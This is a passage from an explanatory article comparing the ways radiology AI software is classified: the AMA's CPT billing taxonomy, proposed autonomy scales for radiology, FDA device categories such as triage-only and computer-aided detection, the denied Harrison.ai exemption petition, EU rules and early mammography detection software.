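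This is clearer, but some common radiology software still fits badly. A program that measures the former smoker's spot at 14 millimetres seems to be neither assistive, because it produces a number, nor augmentative, because it only measures. The revised text also says that assistive outputs may include terms such as "likelihood of" or "risk for". If a program reports a 70% likelihood of cancer, the wording suggests the assistive class but the number suggests the augmentative one. The Panel will have to decide such cases one application at a time.

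The changes to the autonomous class mostly concern oversight. Software at every level must report the parameters behind its conclusion. At Level II, the physician must have a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the physician must also review the software's performance, typically over several interventions, to see whether treatment is meeting its goals. Under the older wording, the physician's only stated role at Level III was to contest a decision.

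Software that fits the taxonomy is not guaranteed a code. The AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that the Panel accepted augmentative codes at its May meeting for software that analyses breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer tissue. The Panel rejected a code for an AI score of cancer risk based on medical images, and the application for an AI program that triages blood-vessel problems in the brain was withdrawn. The summary gives no reasons for these outcomes.

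### Why this scheme came into use

When the working group presented its taxonomy in 2021, CPT had one code classified as AI. The AMA counts 43 in the 2027 edition, ten of them new. Hospital billing systems already used CPT, so nobody had to persuade hospitals to adopt another scale. A company that wants a code has to describe its product to the Editorial Panel, and both use Appendix S to choose the wording. No comparable panel applies the other scales, so a manufacturer can ignore Shujaat's levels without consequence.

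The Panel also needs to know less than a safety regulator does, mainly how much work remains for the physician, so that the code can reflect what she did. Suppose two programs report chest X-rays on their own, and one misses 1% of cancers while the other misses 10%. A safety regulator would treat them very differently, but the billing scheme classes both as autonomous because both leave the radiologist with the same amount of work. The classes also do not specify which patients or scanners the software can handle, or who takes over if it fails. Device regulators have to consider all of this, and they have not replaced their own categories with the AMA's.

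More capable software does not always reduce the physician's work. Frank and colleagues say that assistive software does not reduce it, and that complex AI output can even add to it. They also rejected "automated" as a name for the top class. A hospital could automatically run a program that calculates volumes on every chest CT, even though the result has proven useful for only some patients. An insurer then could not tell whether anyone had judged the service necessary for a particular patient.

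A code does not guarantee payment either. The AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* states that a code implies neither endorsement nor coverage. Most AI services have temporary Category III codes, which let insurers and researchers collect data on a new service before the evidence is strong enough for a permanent code.

The scheme works least well for software that needs no physician. In the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* (2025), Frank says a code's core function is to describe the physician's work, and fully autonomous software leaves little of that to describe. Applications for such services are increasing. An AMA committee has proposed a new category, Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses, for software that produces a medically useful result with no physician directly involved at the time. The AMA's *CPT® workgroups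 and committees* lists the category as still under development.

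## Scales made for radiology

General scales must use the same terms for a dental drill, a drug pump and an X-ray program, whereas a scale for radiology alone can follow the steps of a reading, from handling the image to signing the report. Radiologists and software companies have proposed several such scales. All of them use elements of the levels of driving automation, but they differ in the order in which software takes over the steps.

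### From image storage to automatic reports

*Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) keeps all six levels of driving automation and most of their names. Its four authors worked at DeepTek, an Indian company that develops AI for medical imaging, and one also worked at a hospital.

At Level 0, No Automation, the radiologist does everything by hand, from taking the image and processing the film to making the diagnosis. Ghuwalewala and colleagues consider this stage long past, because hospitals now store and process images digitally.

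Level 1, Radiologist Assistance, is mostly digital image handling. Software stores the former smoker's X-ray, retrieves the one from three years earlier, and lets the radiologist adjust the contrast or stitch images together. The software doesn't interpret the images, so she reads, decides and reports as she would with film. Little of this software is AI in the usual sense, and a radiologist with a modern screen and no diagnostic software is already at Level 1.

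At Level 2, Partial Automation, software sets priorities under supervision. It might move the man's X-ray up the queue, but no diagnosis is final until the radiologist approves it. Ghuwalewala and colleagues also discuss radiomics here, which turns an image into many measurements of texture, brightness and shape that a program can use to predict the course of a disease. Level 2 therefore includes both a program that reorders a worklist and one that estimates a cancer patient's prognosis, although the second affects treatment much more directly. Ghuwalewala and colleagues blame slow progress at this level on the cost of expert labelling, strict data laws and expensive computing.

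At Level 3, Conditional Automation, software diagnoses and decides without supervision as long as it operates under the predefined conditions in which its developers trained it. If those conditions do not hold, a radiologist must be available to override the result. This is the biggest jump on the scale, because software that at Level 2 might only have changed a patient's place in the queue can now conclude by itself that the patient's lungs are clear.

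Ghuwalewala and colleagues do not specify who notices when the conditions fail. In one of their examples, a program trained to detect COVID-19 on data from Hong Kong hospitals performed extremely well on Chinese data but worse on German data from a different population. A program used on an unfamiliar population may still return an answer for every scan, and a radiologist who is not supervising it has no reason to look. Ghuwalewala and colleagues want Level 3 software to highlight the suspicious area as well as give a verdict. This would help a radiologist who is already checking a scan, but it would not help her decide which scans to check.

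At Level 4, High Automation, the radiologist steps in only when the software flags a complex case. The software must work across hospitals, scanners and populations, so developers would have to test it on data from many sources. Ghuwalewala and colleagues cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Because privacy laws make it hard to pool scans from different countries, they suggest federated learning, which trains a shared model at each hospital without moving the scans.

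Between Level 3 and Level 4, Ghuwalewala and colleagues remove the limits on operating conditions but keep the human fallback, whereas the driving scale does the opposite. A program that reads only chest X-rays from one hospital, and never needs help with them, has no obvious place on their scale.

Report writing appears only at Level 5, Full Automation, where software handles a case from the first diagnosis to the finished report. At Levels 3 and 4 the software makes diagnoses, but it is unclear who records or signs them. Software can now draft a report for a radiologist to edit and sign, which combines a Level 5 task with Level 2 supervision. This combination does not fit the order of the levels, which places report writing after independent diagnosis.

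Even a Level 5 system would need maintenance. Its accuracy can decline when a hospital buys a new scanner, when a disease becomes more or less common, or when doctors change the definition of a disease. Ghuwalewala and colleagues therefore want people to monitor these systems continuously and adjust them.

They define full automation but predict that "the final decision will be made by human radiologists", because a reliable diagnosis needs a human expert's knowledge. They expect AI to produce preliminary diagnoses and reports under a radiologist's supervision. They classify a diagnosis that needs a radiologist's approval as Level 2, so their prediction, taken literally, is that radiology will stay at Level 2 while the software becomes good enough for Level 5.

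The contradiction arises because their levels mix what software can do with what a hospital lets it do. A program may be able to report an X-ray from start to finish, but the hospital using it may require a radiologist to approve every report. SAE International's J3016 avoids this problem by grading the roles that designers assign to the person and the system.

Ghuwalewala, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) had posted a preprint under the same title a year earlier, and they changed parts of it before publication. The preprint described Level 5 systems as resilient to declining accuracy, with no mention of people monitoring them. In it, they expected hospitals to use Level 4 software mainly for triage, the task that defines Level 2. The preprint also lacked the sentence about the final decision, although they already expected radiologists to supervise. It named DeepTek as a company that keeps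 experts "in the loop", an approach that the published version recommends without naming the company. DeepTek has a commercial reason to favour a future in which radiologists supervise its software, though the prediction may still be right.

The journal's page for *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* lists 15 citing articles, which amount to ten separate works. Five are the same statement by radiology societies, printed in five journals, and two are the Spanish and English versions of one article, which contains its own scale.

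### Sorting normal scans from abnormal ones

That article, *The legal regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union*, is a guide for radiologists by Morales Santos, Lojo Lendoiro and colleagues at four Spanish hospitals (2024). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which they expect to include most radiology AI. They consider "oversight" vague, so they define levels based on which scans a radiologist checks.

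Level 0 is traditional reading without software. At Level 0.1, an older computer-aided detection program marks possible lesions, and the radiologist does the rest. The higher levels are easier to compare using the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays. In that example, the program flagged 116 X-rays and wrongly cleared two that showed cancer.

- At Level 1, Partial Automation, the program makes a recommendation on each X-ray, and the radiologist checks and approves all 1,000 reports.
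- At Level 2, Conditional Automation, she checks the 116, plus any on which the program is undecided. The other reports go out as normal on the strength of the program's prediction.
- At Level 3, High Automation, the program also diagnoses most of the 116, and she sees only the complex cases on which it asks for help or cannot act.
- At Level 4, Total Automation, the program interprets every kind of scan that a radiologist would, recommends further imaging, and sends its reports straight to the medical record.

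Morales Santos and colleagues' scale describes the radiologist's workload much more clearly than Ghuwalewala and colleagues' does. It also has a separate level for software that releases only normal results, a real intermediate stage that most of the general scales miss. Its numbering is confusing, though, because Partial, Conditional and High Automation are Levels 1, 2 and 3, while in the driving standard and Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale they are Levels 2, 3 and 4.

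Level 0.1 is also awkward, partly because SAE International rules out fractions. Morales Santos and colleagues put first-generation detection software there because they do not consider it AI in the strict sense, so the legal duty of oversight would not apply. A modern program that learned from examples would be at Level 1, even though it might circle the same spot. The distinction may matter legally, but the radiologist would treat both programs' marks the same way.

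Level 2 raises a more serious legal problem. According to Morales Santos and colleagues, who wrote in 2023, before the AI Act was final, the Act does not provide for high-risk systems to act autonomously, so a radiologist who fails to oversee one breaks the law. This is a strict reading of a requirement that people be able to oversee a system effectively. Yet they count Level 2 as supervised, even though no radiologist checks the scans that the program labels as normal.

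Morales Santos and colleagues warn in their section on liability that a radiologist could face criminal charges if software wrongly classifies an image as normal and she issues a normal report without any oversight. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, a Level 2 program would send out two such reports, because the radiologist is not supposed to look at images it classifies as normal. The paper does not specify who would sign these reports.

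They are more precise than Festor and colleagues about who is liable for an error. Software has no legal personality in the EU, so it cannot be liable. At Level 1, the radiologist is always liable. At Levels 2 and 3, the radiologist is liable in the first instance, but if she can show that she supervised diligently and that the system caused the error, the patient could bring a claim against the manufacturer for a defective product. At Level 4, they expect strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault.

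### How the scale changed in a Romanian review

Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025) present the same scale in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review of medical liability that focuses on Romania. They almost certainly took it from the Spanish guide, which they cite and whose levels have the same numbers and names, including the unusual 0.1. Morales Santos and colleagues in turn credit earlier levels for radiology to Ghuwalewala and colleagues and to Jaremko, Azar and colleagues (2019), whose *Canadian Association of Radiologists White Paper on Ethical and Legal Issues* covers both levels of autonomy and liability.

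Ungureanu and colleagues mistakenly refer to five levels when they list six, but their change to Level 2 matters more. In the Spanish guide, the radiologist does not oversee negative results. In the Romanian review, she also describes the normal cases, using the program's prediction. She would then work on all 1,000 reports instead of about 116, and Level 2 would lose most of its intended time savings and most of its difference from Level 1.

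Ungureanu and colleagues do not explain the change, which might be a misreading or a deliberate attempt to keep a doctor involved. Either way, two hospitals could cite the same level of the same scale while one has a radiologist write up every normal scan and the other has nobody look at them.

### A level for each report

In *Standardizing disclosure of artificial intelligence in radiology reports* (2026), a short article in European Radiology, Bergui and Stecco propose printing a level at the foot of each report to show how much AI contributed to it. They compare this to labelling allergens in food. Their sample footer reads, "Level 2: draft from key findings, radiologist-approved."

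At Level 0, the radiologist writes the report unaided. At Level 1, software checks the grammar or inserts stock phrases, such as a description of the scanning technique. At Level 2, the radiologist types brief notes, for instance "lung nodule, 1 cm, sharp edge", and software expands them into prose for her to review. At Level 3, software analyses the image and drafts the complete report, which she validates. At Level 4, software finalises routine reports, such as those on normal mammograms, and radiologists audit a sample. At Level 5, software handles everything and radiologists only supervise.

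These levels apply to individual reports, whereas most of the other scales apply to a device or one of its functions. A radiologist could use the same program to expand her notes into a Level 2 report for one patient and to draft a Level 3 report from another patient's image. The manufacturer therefore couldn't assign the program a single level, and someone, or the reporting software, would have to record how each report was produced.

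Bergui and Stecco usefully distinguish Level 2 from Level 3, although a radiologist approves the report at both levels and the finished text could be identical. Suppose a former smoker's image shows a nodule. At Level 2, the radiologist has looked at the image and found the nodule herself, so an error in the software's text will probably conflict with what she remembers seeing. At Level 3, the software has looked first. If it misses the nodule, she has to find it despite having a fluent, apparently complete draft in front of her that doesn't mention it. The patient's family doctor therefore has good reason to want to know which level produced the report.

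The scale works less well for AI that influences the diagnosis without writing any of the report. Suppose a program circles the spot on the man's X-ray, and the radiologist, who would otherwise have missed it, dictates the report herself. Level 0 doesn't fit because it means no AI was used, and Level 1 covers only minor help with the text. A footer based on these levels could disclose a grammar check but omit the program that found the cancer. Adding a second line for detection and measurement would fix this but make the footer longer.

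Level 4 has a similar gap. If radiologists audit one report in 20, the family doctor can learn from the label how the hospital generally handles such reports, but he needs to know whether anyone checked this one. The audit trail Bergui and Stecco suggest could supply that information. They also mention that a patient might want to know that AI generated 80% of a report. That percentage would be of little use, since the most important sentence may be only five words long, reporting that the lungs are clear.

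Bergui and Stecco present the scheme as a starting point. They want patients, radiologists, developers, insurers and regulators to agree on which disclosures should be mandatory, and they suggest that the European Society of Radiology coordinate pilot studies. The studies would have to show whether disclosure improves safety or trust. A footer might lead some doctors to check a report more carefully and others to dismiss a correct one.

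### Shorter versions

The radiology trade press discussed borrowing the driving levels before most of these papers appeared. AuntMinnie's *Self-driving doctors?* suggested a similar model for medicine in about 2017. A year or so later, Elad Walach, founder and chief executive of the radiology AI company Aidoc, set out a scale in Radiology Today's *Driving AI Adoption*.

Walach treats Levels 1 and 2 together. They cover prioritisation and computer-aided detection and diagnosis, and only the radiologist makes decisions. At Level 3, software would handle certain conditions, such as tuberculosis on chest X-rays, without a radiologist's confirmation. Levels 4 and 5 would cover every situation. He considers them almost infeasible in the near future because rare cases are so complex and varied. He argues that radiology should stop at Level 3.

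Walach stops there partly because of a mistake about cars. He describes Level 4 vehicles as autonomous in all driving environments, but in the driving standard only Level 5 has no limits, as AuntMinnie's article correctly reported. A tuberculosis program that never needs a radiologist as a backup resembles a Level 4 car, however narrow its task. Walach therefore accepts in practice a kind of automation that he rejects when it is called Level 4.

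Wang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *CopilotCAD*, describe only three levels, L1, L4 and L5. At L1, where they place most current systems, software gives preliminary results for a radiologist to review. At L4, it makes detailed diagnostic suggestions that an expert "may refine or validate". At L5, it gives its conclusions directly to patients and chats with them about what to do next. The researchers place their own system between L2 and L3, which they don't define. The system measures organs on a scan and suggests how to complete a sentence of the report. The radiologist can accept the suggestion with the Tab key or change it.

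The word "may" makes it unclear whether anyone has to check an L4 diagnosis. Wang and colleagues say that the L4 systems they name require radiologist oversight. If so, a radiologist has to review the software's suggestions at both L1 and L4, and the two levels differ mainly in how detailed those suggestions are.

### Definitions by level

The table sets out the three fuller scales. For the one that Ungureanu and colleagues reproduced, it uses the Spanish version. At Level 3, a radiologist approves every report on Bergui and Stecco's scale and only the complex ones on Morales Santos and colleagues' scale. On Ghuwalewala and colleagues' scale, reports that meet the set conditions do not need a radiologist's approval at that level.

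| Scale and level | What the software does with the data | Who interprets the image | Who writes or signs off the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ghuwalewala and colleagues** | | | |
| 0, No Automation | Nothing | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 1, Radiologist Assistance | Stores, retrieves and adjusts images | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 2, Partial Automation | Prioritises cases, extracts measurements | Radiologist, with software's help | Radiologist approves every diagnosis |
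| 3, Conditional Automation | Analyses scans that meet set conditions | Software; radiologist if conditions fail | Not stated; software's decision needs no approval |
| 4, High Automation | Analyses scans from varied sources | Software; radiologist if it asks for help | Not stated; software's decision usually needs no approval |
| 5, Full Automation | Handles the whole case | Software | Software writes; radiologist expected to keep the final decision |
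| **Morales Santos and colleagues** | | | |
| 0, Traditional | Nothing | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 0.1, Computer-aided detection | Marks possible lesions | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 1, Partial Automation | Makes a recommendation on each scan | Radiologist, with software's help | Radiologist approves every report |
| 2, Conditional Automation | Separates normal scans from suspicious ones | Software for normal scans; radiologist for the rest | Radiologist approves all but normal reports |
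| 3, High Automation | Sorts scans and suggests diagnoses | Software; radiologist for complex cases | Radiologist approves complex cases only |
| 4, Total Automation | Handles every type of scan | Software | Software |
| **Bergui and Stecco** | | | |
| 0 | Nothing | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 1 | Checks grammar, inserts stock phrases | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 2 | Expands the radiologist's notes into prose | Radiologist | Radiologist reviews the full text |
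| 3 | Analyses the image and drafts a report | Software first, then radiologist | Radiologist validates every report |
| 4 | Completes routine reports | Software for routine scans | Software for routine reports; radiologists audit a sample |
| 5 | Handles the whole case | Software | Software, with radiologists supervising |

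## The labels regulators use: adjunctive, triage-only and standalone

The FDA sorts image-reading software by intended use and has no autonomy levels for it. An adjunctive program supplements a clinician's own reading and does not replace it. A triage-only program may move a scan up for earlier reading but may not offer a diagnosis. A standalone program gives a result that people act on without a clinician interpreting the image. In the United States, software that checks radiology scans for disease is almost always adjunctive or triage-only. The best-known standalone products check photographs of the eye for diabetic disease.

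### Four categories of software

The FDA divides adjunctive and triage-only software into four categories. All four are in class II, the middle risk class, so a new product normally needs 510(k) clearance.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks the places on an image that may need attention. The FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) describes these as "portions of a radiology image that may reveal abnormalities". The reclassification covers software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. A program that circles the spot on the former smoker's X-ray would be CADe. The radiologist must still read the whole image, including unmarked areas, and work out what each mark means. The software is "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist",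 and its makers may not offer it for triage or for recommending a diagnosis.

Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) characterises a finding. The radiologist finds the spot and the program assesses how suspicious it looks. The current regulation, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, leaves "diagnostic and patient management decisions" to the clinical user. The category began in July 2017 with QuantX, made by Quantitative Insights, according to *FDA classifies three radiology devices into class*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

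Some programs do both jobs, for example by highlighting an area of a mammogram and giving it a malignancy score. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025) added this combined category, CADe/x, to the regulations in June 2025, although the classification had applied since May 2018. The radiologist must still read the full image and make the diagnosis, but she now has the program's output on both where to look and what is there.

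Computer-aided triage (CADt) notifies clinicians that a scan may be urgent. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), it may not mark or highlight a location in the original image, it "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases". The clinician therefore still does all the work she would have done without the software, but does it sooner for some patients. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these programs also bars them from reporting any other information they derive from the image.

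The FDA requires different evidence for different categories. Makers of CADe and CADx software must show that it improves "reader performance", meaning that clinicians do better with it than without it. Makers of triage software must show that it triages effectively, for instance by shortening the wait before someone reviews an urgent scan. The FDA also asks for "standalone performance testing", which measures the program's accuracy by itself. The phrase is confusing because a program can pass this test and still have a label that forbids standalone use.

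### Viz.ai's stroke alert

The triage category began with ContaCT, a Viz.ai program that looks for a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries. Doctors can often reopen the artery, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Normally a radiologist reads the CT angiogram, a scan taken with dye in the blood vessels, then phones a neurovascular specialist. ContaCT analyses a copy of the scan in parallel and alerts the specialist directly.

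The FDA granted Viz.ai's De Novo request for ContaCT in February 2018. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for ContaCT*, reproduced on the *ContaCT* page of Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, explains the decision. The program traces the large vessels, measures how far the dye extends along them, and sends an alert if the length is below a fixed threshold of 60 millimetres. The specialist receives a notification of a suspected blockage and a link to preview the scan on a phone, but not the measurement or a mark showing where the blockage might be. Only neurovascular specialists and people with similar training may use the phone application, and their hospital must authorise them first.

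The label forbids diagnostic use "beyond notification". The preview is a compressed copy, so the specialist "still needs to review the images on a clinical workstation", as the FDA said when it announced the decision. The program also has no information about the patient except the scan, so the specialist has to establish when the symptoms began, whether the patient's arm is weak, and other such facts before treating anyone.

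Viz.ai's evidence did not support a diagnostic claim either. The company tested the program on 300 stored scans from two American sites. Neuroradiologists had identified a blockage in about half of the scans. The program's sensitivity was 87.8%, which means it missed roughly 18 blockages, and its specificity was 89.6%. Viz.ai did not test whether the program helped clinicians read scans better, reasoning that the notification was the program's only diagnostic output.

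The company also compared notification times in 44 cases where the program had correctly found a blockage and the radiologist's report recorded when she called the specialist. On average, the radiologist called 58.7 minutes after the scan, and the program sent its alert after 7.3 minutes. The alert came first in 42 of the 44 cases.

The 51-minute saving leaves out every blockage the program missed, for which it saved no time. The FDA acknowledged that this selection might bias the result but judged the difference too large for bias to explain. The study also measured only the time to notification. The FDA linked earlier notification to better health by citing research in which each minute saved before treatment added an average of 4.2 days of healthy life. At that rate, 51 minutes would add about seven months, but only if the hospital lost none of that time finding an ambulance or an operating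 room.

The 87.8% sensitivity was acceptable because a radiologist still reads the scan in the usual way, so a patient whose blockage the program misses is no worse off than before. If the program raises a false alarm, the specialist loses a few minutes. The FDA concluded that a missed case carried "no risk compared to standard of care". That conclusion would no longer hold if the label allowed the specialist or the radiologist to rely on the program's answer, because the 18 patients whose blockages it missed might then go untreated.

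Viz.ai later renamed the program Viz LVO. The 2022 description on Innolitics contains the same restrictions on diagnosis.

### One algorithm under several labels

ContaCT has to trace the arteries and measure the dye before it can send an alert, so it computes more than it is allowed to show. If Viz.ai displayed the point where the dye stopped, the program would no longer fit the triage category, even with the same algorithm. The label describes how people may use a program's output and is a poor guide to the program's capabilities.

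Suppose a company has an algorithm that finds spots on chest X-rays and estimates the chance that each is cancer. The company could seek any of these labels for it. The standalone row is hypothetical.

| Label | What people see | What the radiologist must still do | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage-only (CADt) | An alert that the X-ray may need early review | Read every X-ray, flagged or not | Urgent scans reach a reader sooner |
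| Adjunctive, detection (CADe) | A circle around the spot | Read the whole image and characterise the spot | Radiologists perform better with it |
| Adjunctive, diagnosis (CADx) | "70%" for a spot the radiologist has picked out | Find the spot and decide what to do | Radiologists perform better with it |
| Adjunctive, both (CADe/x) | A circle and "70%" | Read the whole image and decide what to do | Radiologists perform better with it |
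| Standalone | "Cancer suspected: refer for CT" | Nothing | The program is accurate enough alone |

A company might choose the triage label because it can test the program on stored scans without recruiting radiologists for a reader study. A hospital would therefore learn little about accuracy from the label, and a triage program could well be better at finding cancer than a competing program that marks suspected cancers on the scan.

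The FDA has recently authorised both kinds of product for mammograms. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) lists 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June, 59 of them in radiology. Among the mammography products, MammoSightAI only flags examinations as suspicious, while Lunit INSIGHT MMG gives malignancy scores and heatmaps. The two products use different companies' algorithms, so they aren't an example of one algorithm under two labels, but they show how differently manufacturers may present an analysis of the same kind of image.

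### When silence becomes a result

If a triage program sends alerts for suspected strokes, a radiologist will also notice when it doesn't send one. She may take the missing alert to mean that the scan is normal, though the program's makers did not intend it as a signal, and look at the scan less carefully or leave it until later.

The figures for ContaCT show why a radiologist might be tempted to treat unflagged scans as negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 scans show a blockage. With the sensitivity and specificity from Viz.ai's study, the program would flag about 88 of the 100, along with 94 scans that show no blockage. Of the 818 scans it did not flag, only 12 would contain a blockage. A radiologist who treated those 818 as negative would be right more than 98% of the time and would learn from experience to trust the program, but she would give up her best chance of catching the 12 blockages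 it missed.

The FDA foresaw some of this. Its list of risks for triage software includes clinicians using the output "for primary interpretation" and alerts for some patients delaying the review of others. Manufacturers also warn against relying on the output for interpretation. For example, the label for Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a head-scan program that the FDA (2023) cleared as triage software, prohibits using its results to exclude a finding or as the sole basis for a clinical decision.

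These warnings are evidence that regulators and manufacturers consider the misuse plausible, but they don't establish how often it happens, and the FDA's order gives no estimate. Viz.ai's study could not have detected it, because the study didn't compare clinicians' readings with and without the alerts. A better test would give radiologists a set of scans that included blockages the program had missed, and have half of them read the scans with the program and half without it. If the radiologists using the program missed more of those blockages, the absence of an alert would be influencing them, whatever the label permitted.

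The FDA has limited means of preventing this. Its controls for the category are testing requirements and labelling, which bind the manufacturer. The agency does not generally regulate how doctors practise medicine, and a radiologist who looks at an unflagged scan for ten seconds instead of two minutes leaves no obvious trace. Any autonomy scale that assigns levels from the label, as Lyell and colleagues' classes largely do, may therefore greatly understate the program's influence on the radiologist, because on paper she reads every scan in full.

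### The January 2026 guidance

Some software that supports clinical decisions is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law, sets four criteria for this exemption, and the FDA published new guidance on them on 6 January 2026. Carey quotes the criteria in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain other signals. It must work with medical information, support or advise a health professional, and show the basis for its recommendations so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them.

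A program must meet all four, so anything that analyses an image remains a device however much the radiologist checks its output. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that he therefore expected little effect on traditional radiology AI.

Lotter thought the guidance left more room for large language models, the kind of AI that writes text. Under the guidance, software can take a radiologist's written findings and propose a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, without counting as a device, but the radiologist must review, revise and finalise the summary. He noted that the FDA's 2022 guidance would have treated such software as a device because it recommended a diagnosis.

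The exemption falls close to the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 on Bergui and Stecco's scale, where software goes from expanding the radiologist's notes to drafting the report from the image. The FDA based its similar division on the wording of a statute. Even a radiologist who wrote the findings herself can miss a mistake in the summary. Lotter warned that a language model could generate a wrong recommendation and the clinician could miss it. Under the guidance, the FDA would not have reviewed the program first.

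### The petition to skip 510(k) review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, the Australian company behind Annalise, petitioned the FDA to let some manufacturers sell new CADe, CADx, CADe/x and triage products without a 510(k), though the products would still be devices. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes the company's complaint that existing policies were "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI".

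Traditional 510(k) reviews of the AI devices on Innolitics' list for the second quarter of 2026 took a median of 170.5 days from receipt to decision. Harrison.ai proposed replacing this review with monitoring after sale. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls Skipping Approvals for Radiology AI Aids* (2025), the manufacturer would need an earlier 510(k) clearance, a plan for monitoring the product on the market, and measures for transparency and training. The existing special controls would remain in force.

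The American College of Radiology (ACR) told its members that a company with one cleared product of these types could, within certain limits, launch a similar one without submitting it to the FDA. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones, and that most imaging models had been trained only on past data.

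The law would have treated the petition as granted if the FDA had not answered within 180 days of receiving it. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, counts more than 45 public comments, and Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most opposed the proposal. She also quotes the FDA's 16-page letter at length.

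The FDA argued that clearance of one product does not prove a company competent to make the next. The agency had looked at every 510(k) it cleared over several years under one of its product codes for this software. It had put each one on hold before clearing it, partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or the results, and many came from companies with an earlier authorisation. This is the best evidence in the letter because it bears directly on Harrison.ai's main condition. However, a hold does not prove that a product would have harmed anyone, and the analysis covers only cleared devices under a single code.

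The FDA also refused to treat the categories as interchangeable. Testing whether a program can find a lesion differs from testing the score it gives to a lesion the radiologist has already found, and experience with the first may not help a company much with the second. The patients, data and accepted standard of truth can also all differ between diseases.

Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a program's performance changed. The FDA replied that a radiologist often doesn't know the right answer when she sees the output. If a program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, she may not find out whether it was right until the patient has had a biopsy. If she and the program both miss a cancer, she may not find out for years.

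This is a strong argument, but it weakens one the FDA made in 2020, when it moved CADe software from class III to class II. A commenter asked the agency to require data from use after sale, and it declined, partly because it had received no device reports about these products in ten years. If errors are as hard to recognise as the FDA now says, the lack of reports is weak evidence that the products were working well.

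The FDA recommended predetermined change control plans for companies that want to update their software faster. A manufacturer describes future changes in its submission, along with the tests each must pass, and can then make those changes without another 510(k). Twelve of the 86 authorisations on Innolitics' list referred to such a plan. These plans help a company retrain an existing program but not launch a new one for another disease, which was much of what Harrison.ai had asked for.

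Harrison.ai continued to use the ordinary route while the petition was pending. The FDA (2026) cleared the company's Annalise Enterprise as triage software on a submission dated 12 February.

### The European rule

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose" for intended use. The label, instructions, advertising and manufacturer's clinical evaluation all help define it. A company therefore cannot safely label a program "for triage only" while promoting it as a way to rule out strokes.

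Under Rule 11, the regulation's classification rule for software, a diagnostic program is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

Rule 11 has no separate categories for marking a spot, scoring it or moving the scan up a queue, and it doesn't mention whether a radiologist checks the result. A stroke alert could fall into a high class because a wrong decision about a stroke can kill, although its manufacturer might argue for a lower class because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Two programs for the same disease could be in the same class even if one only advised the radiologist and the other replaced her.

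## Computer-aided detection in screening mammography

The first widely used diagnostic software looked for breast cancer on screening mammograms, the regular breast X-rays for women without symptoms. The FDA approved the ImageChecker M1000, now a Hologic product, on 26 June 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* entry. The program marked areas that might deserve a second look once the radiologist had finished reading.

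The makers of computer-aided detection software wanted to reduce oversights. Only about five in every 1,000 screening mammograms come from a woman with breast cancer, so a radiologist may read for hours without seeing a cancer. Hologic's *ImageChecker D v8.1–8.3 User Manual* compares the software to a spellchecker and cites studies that attribute half of undetected cancers to radiologists simply not noticing them.

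iCAD's *SecondLook Digital for Agfa CR Labeling and User Manual* (2009) describes how another program of this kind chose what to mark. It searched separately for tiny specks of calcium and for dense patches, either of which can be a sign of cancer. It grouped three or more specks into a cluster if they lay within 4.1 millimetres of each other, and it traced the outline of each dense patch. It then calculated features such as how much the specks varied in size and shape, and marked the areas that looked most like cancer, up to a fixed maximum for each patient.

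### Read first, then look at the marks

iCAD prescribed a strict order of work. The radiologist reviewed the patient's history and mammograms, decided whether the woman needed further tests, and only then switched on the marks. She looked again at each marked place and made her final decision. If there were no marks, she had nothing to re-examine.

The radiologist was never to dismiss her own finding because the software had not marked it. Hologic likewise instructed that a user "should not be dissuaded" from investigating an unmarked finding. This rule made sense because SecondLook did not check for changes since the last mammogram, differences between the left and right breasts, thickened skin or a retracted nipple, so a mammogram without marks could still show any of them.

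If followed exactly, this procedure lets the software add recalls (requests that a woman come back for more tests) but never remove them. The software therefore cannot lower sensitivity or raise specificity. It helps on balance only if it finds enough extra cancers to justify the extra recalls.

The marks were a poor guide to which women to recall. In iCAD's own test, SecondLook marked 92% of cancers but put an average of 2.46 false marks on each four-image examination at its most sensitive setting. iCAD warned radiologists that 99.6% of all marks would fall on normal tissue or harmless findings. It also acknowledged that it had tested the software alone and could not predict from the results whether radiologists would find more cancers with it.

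### Payment, spread and the first American results

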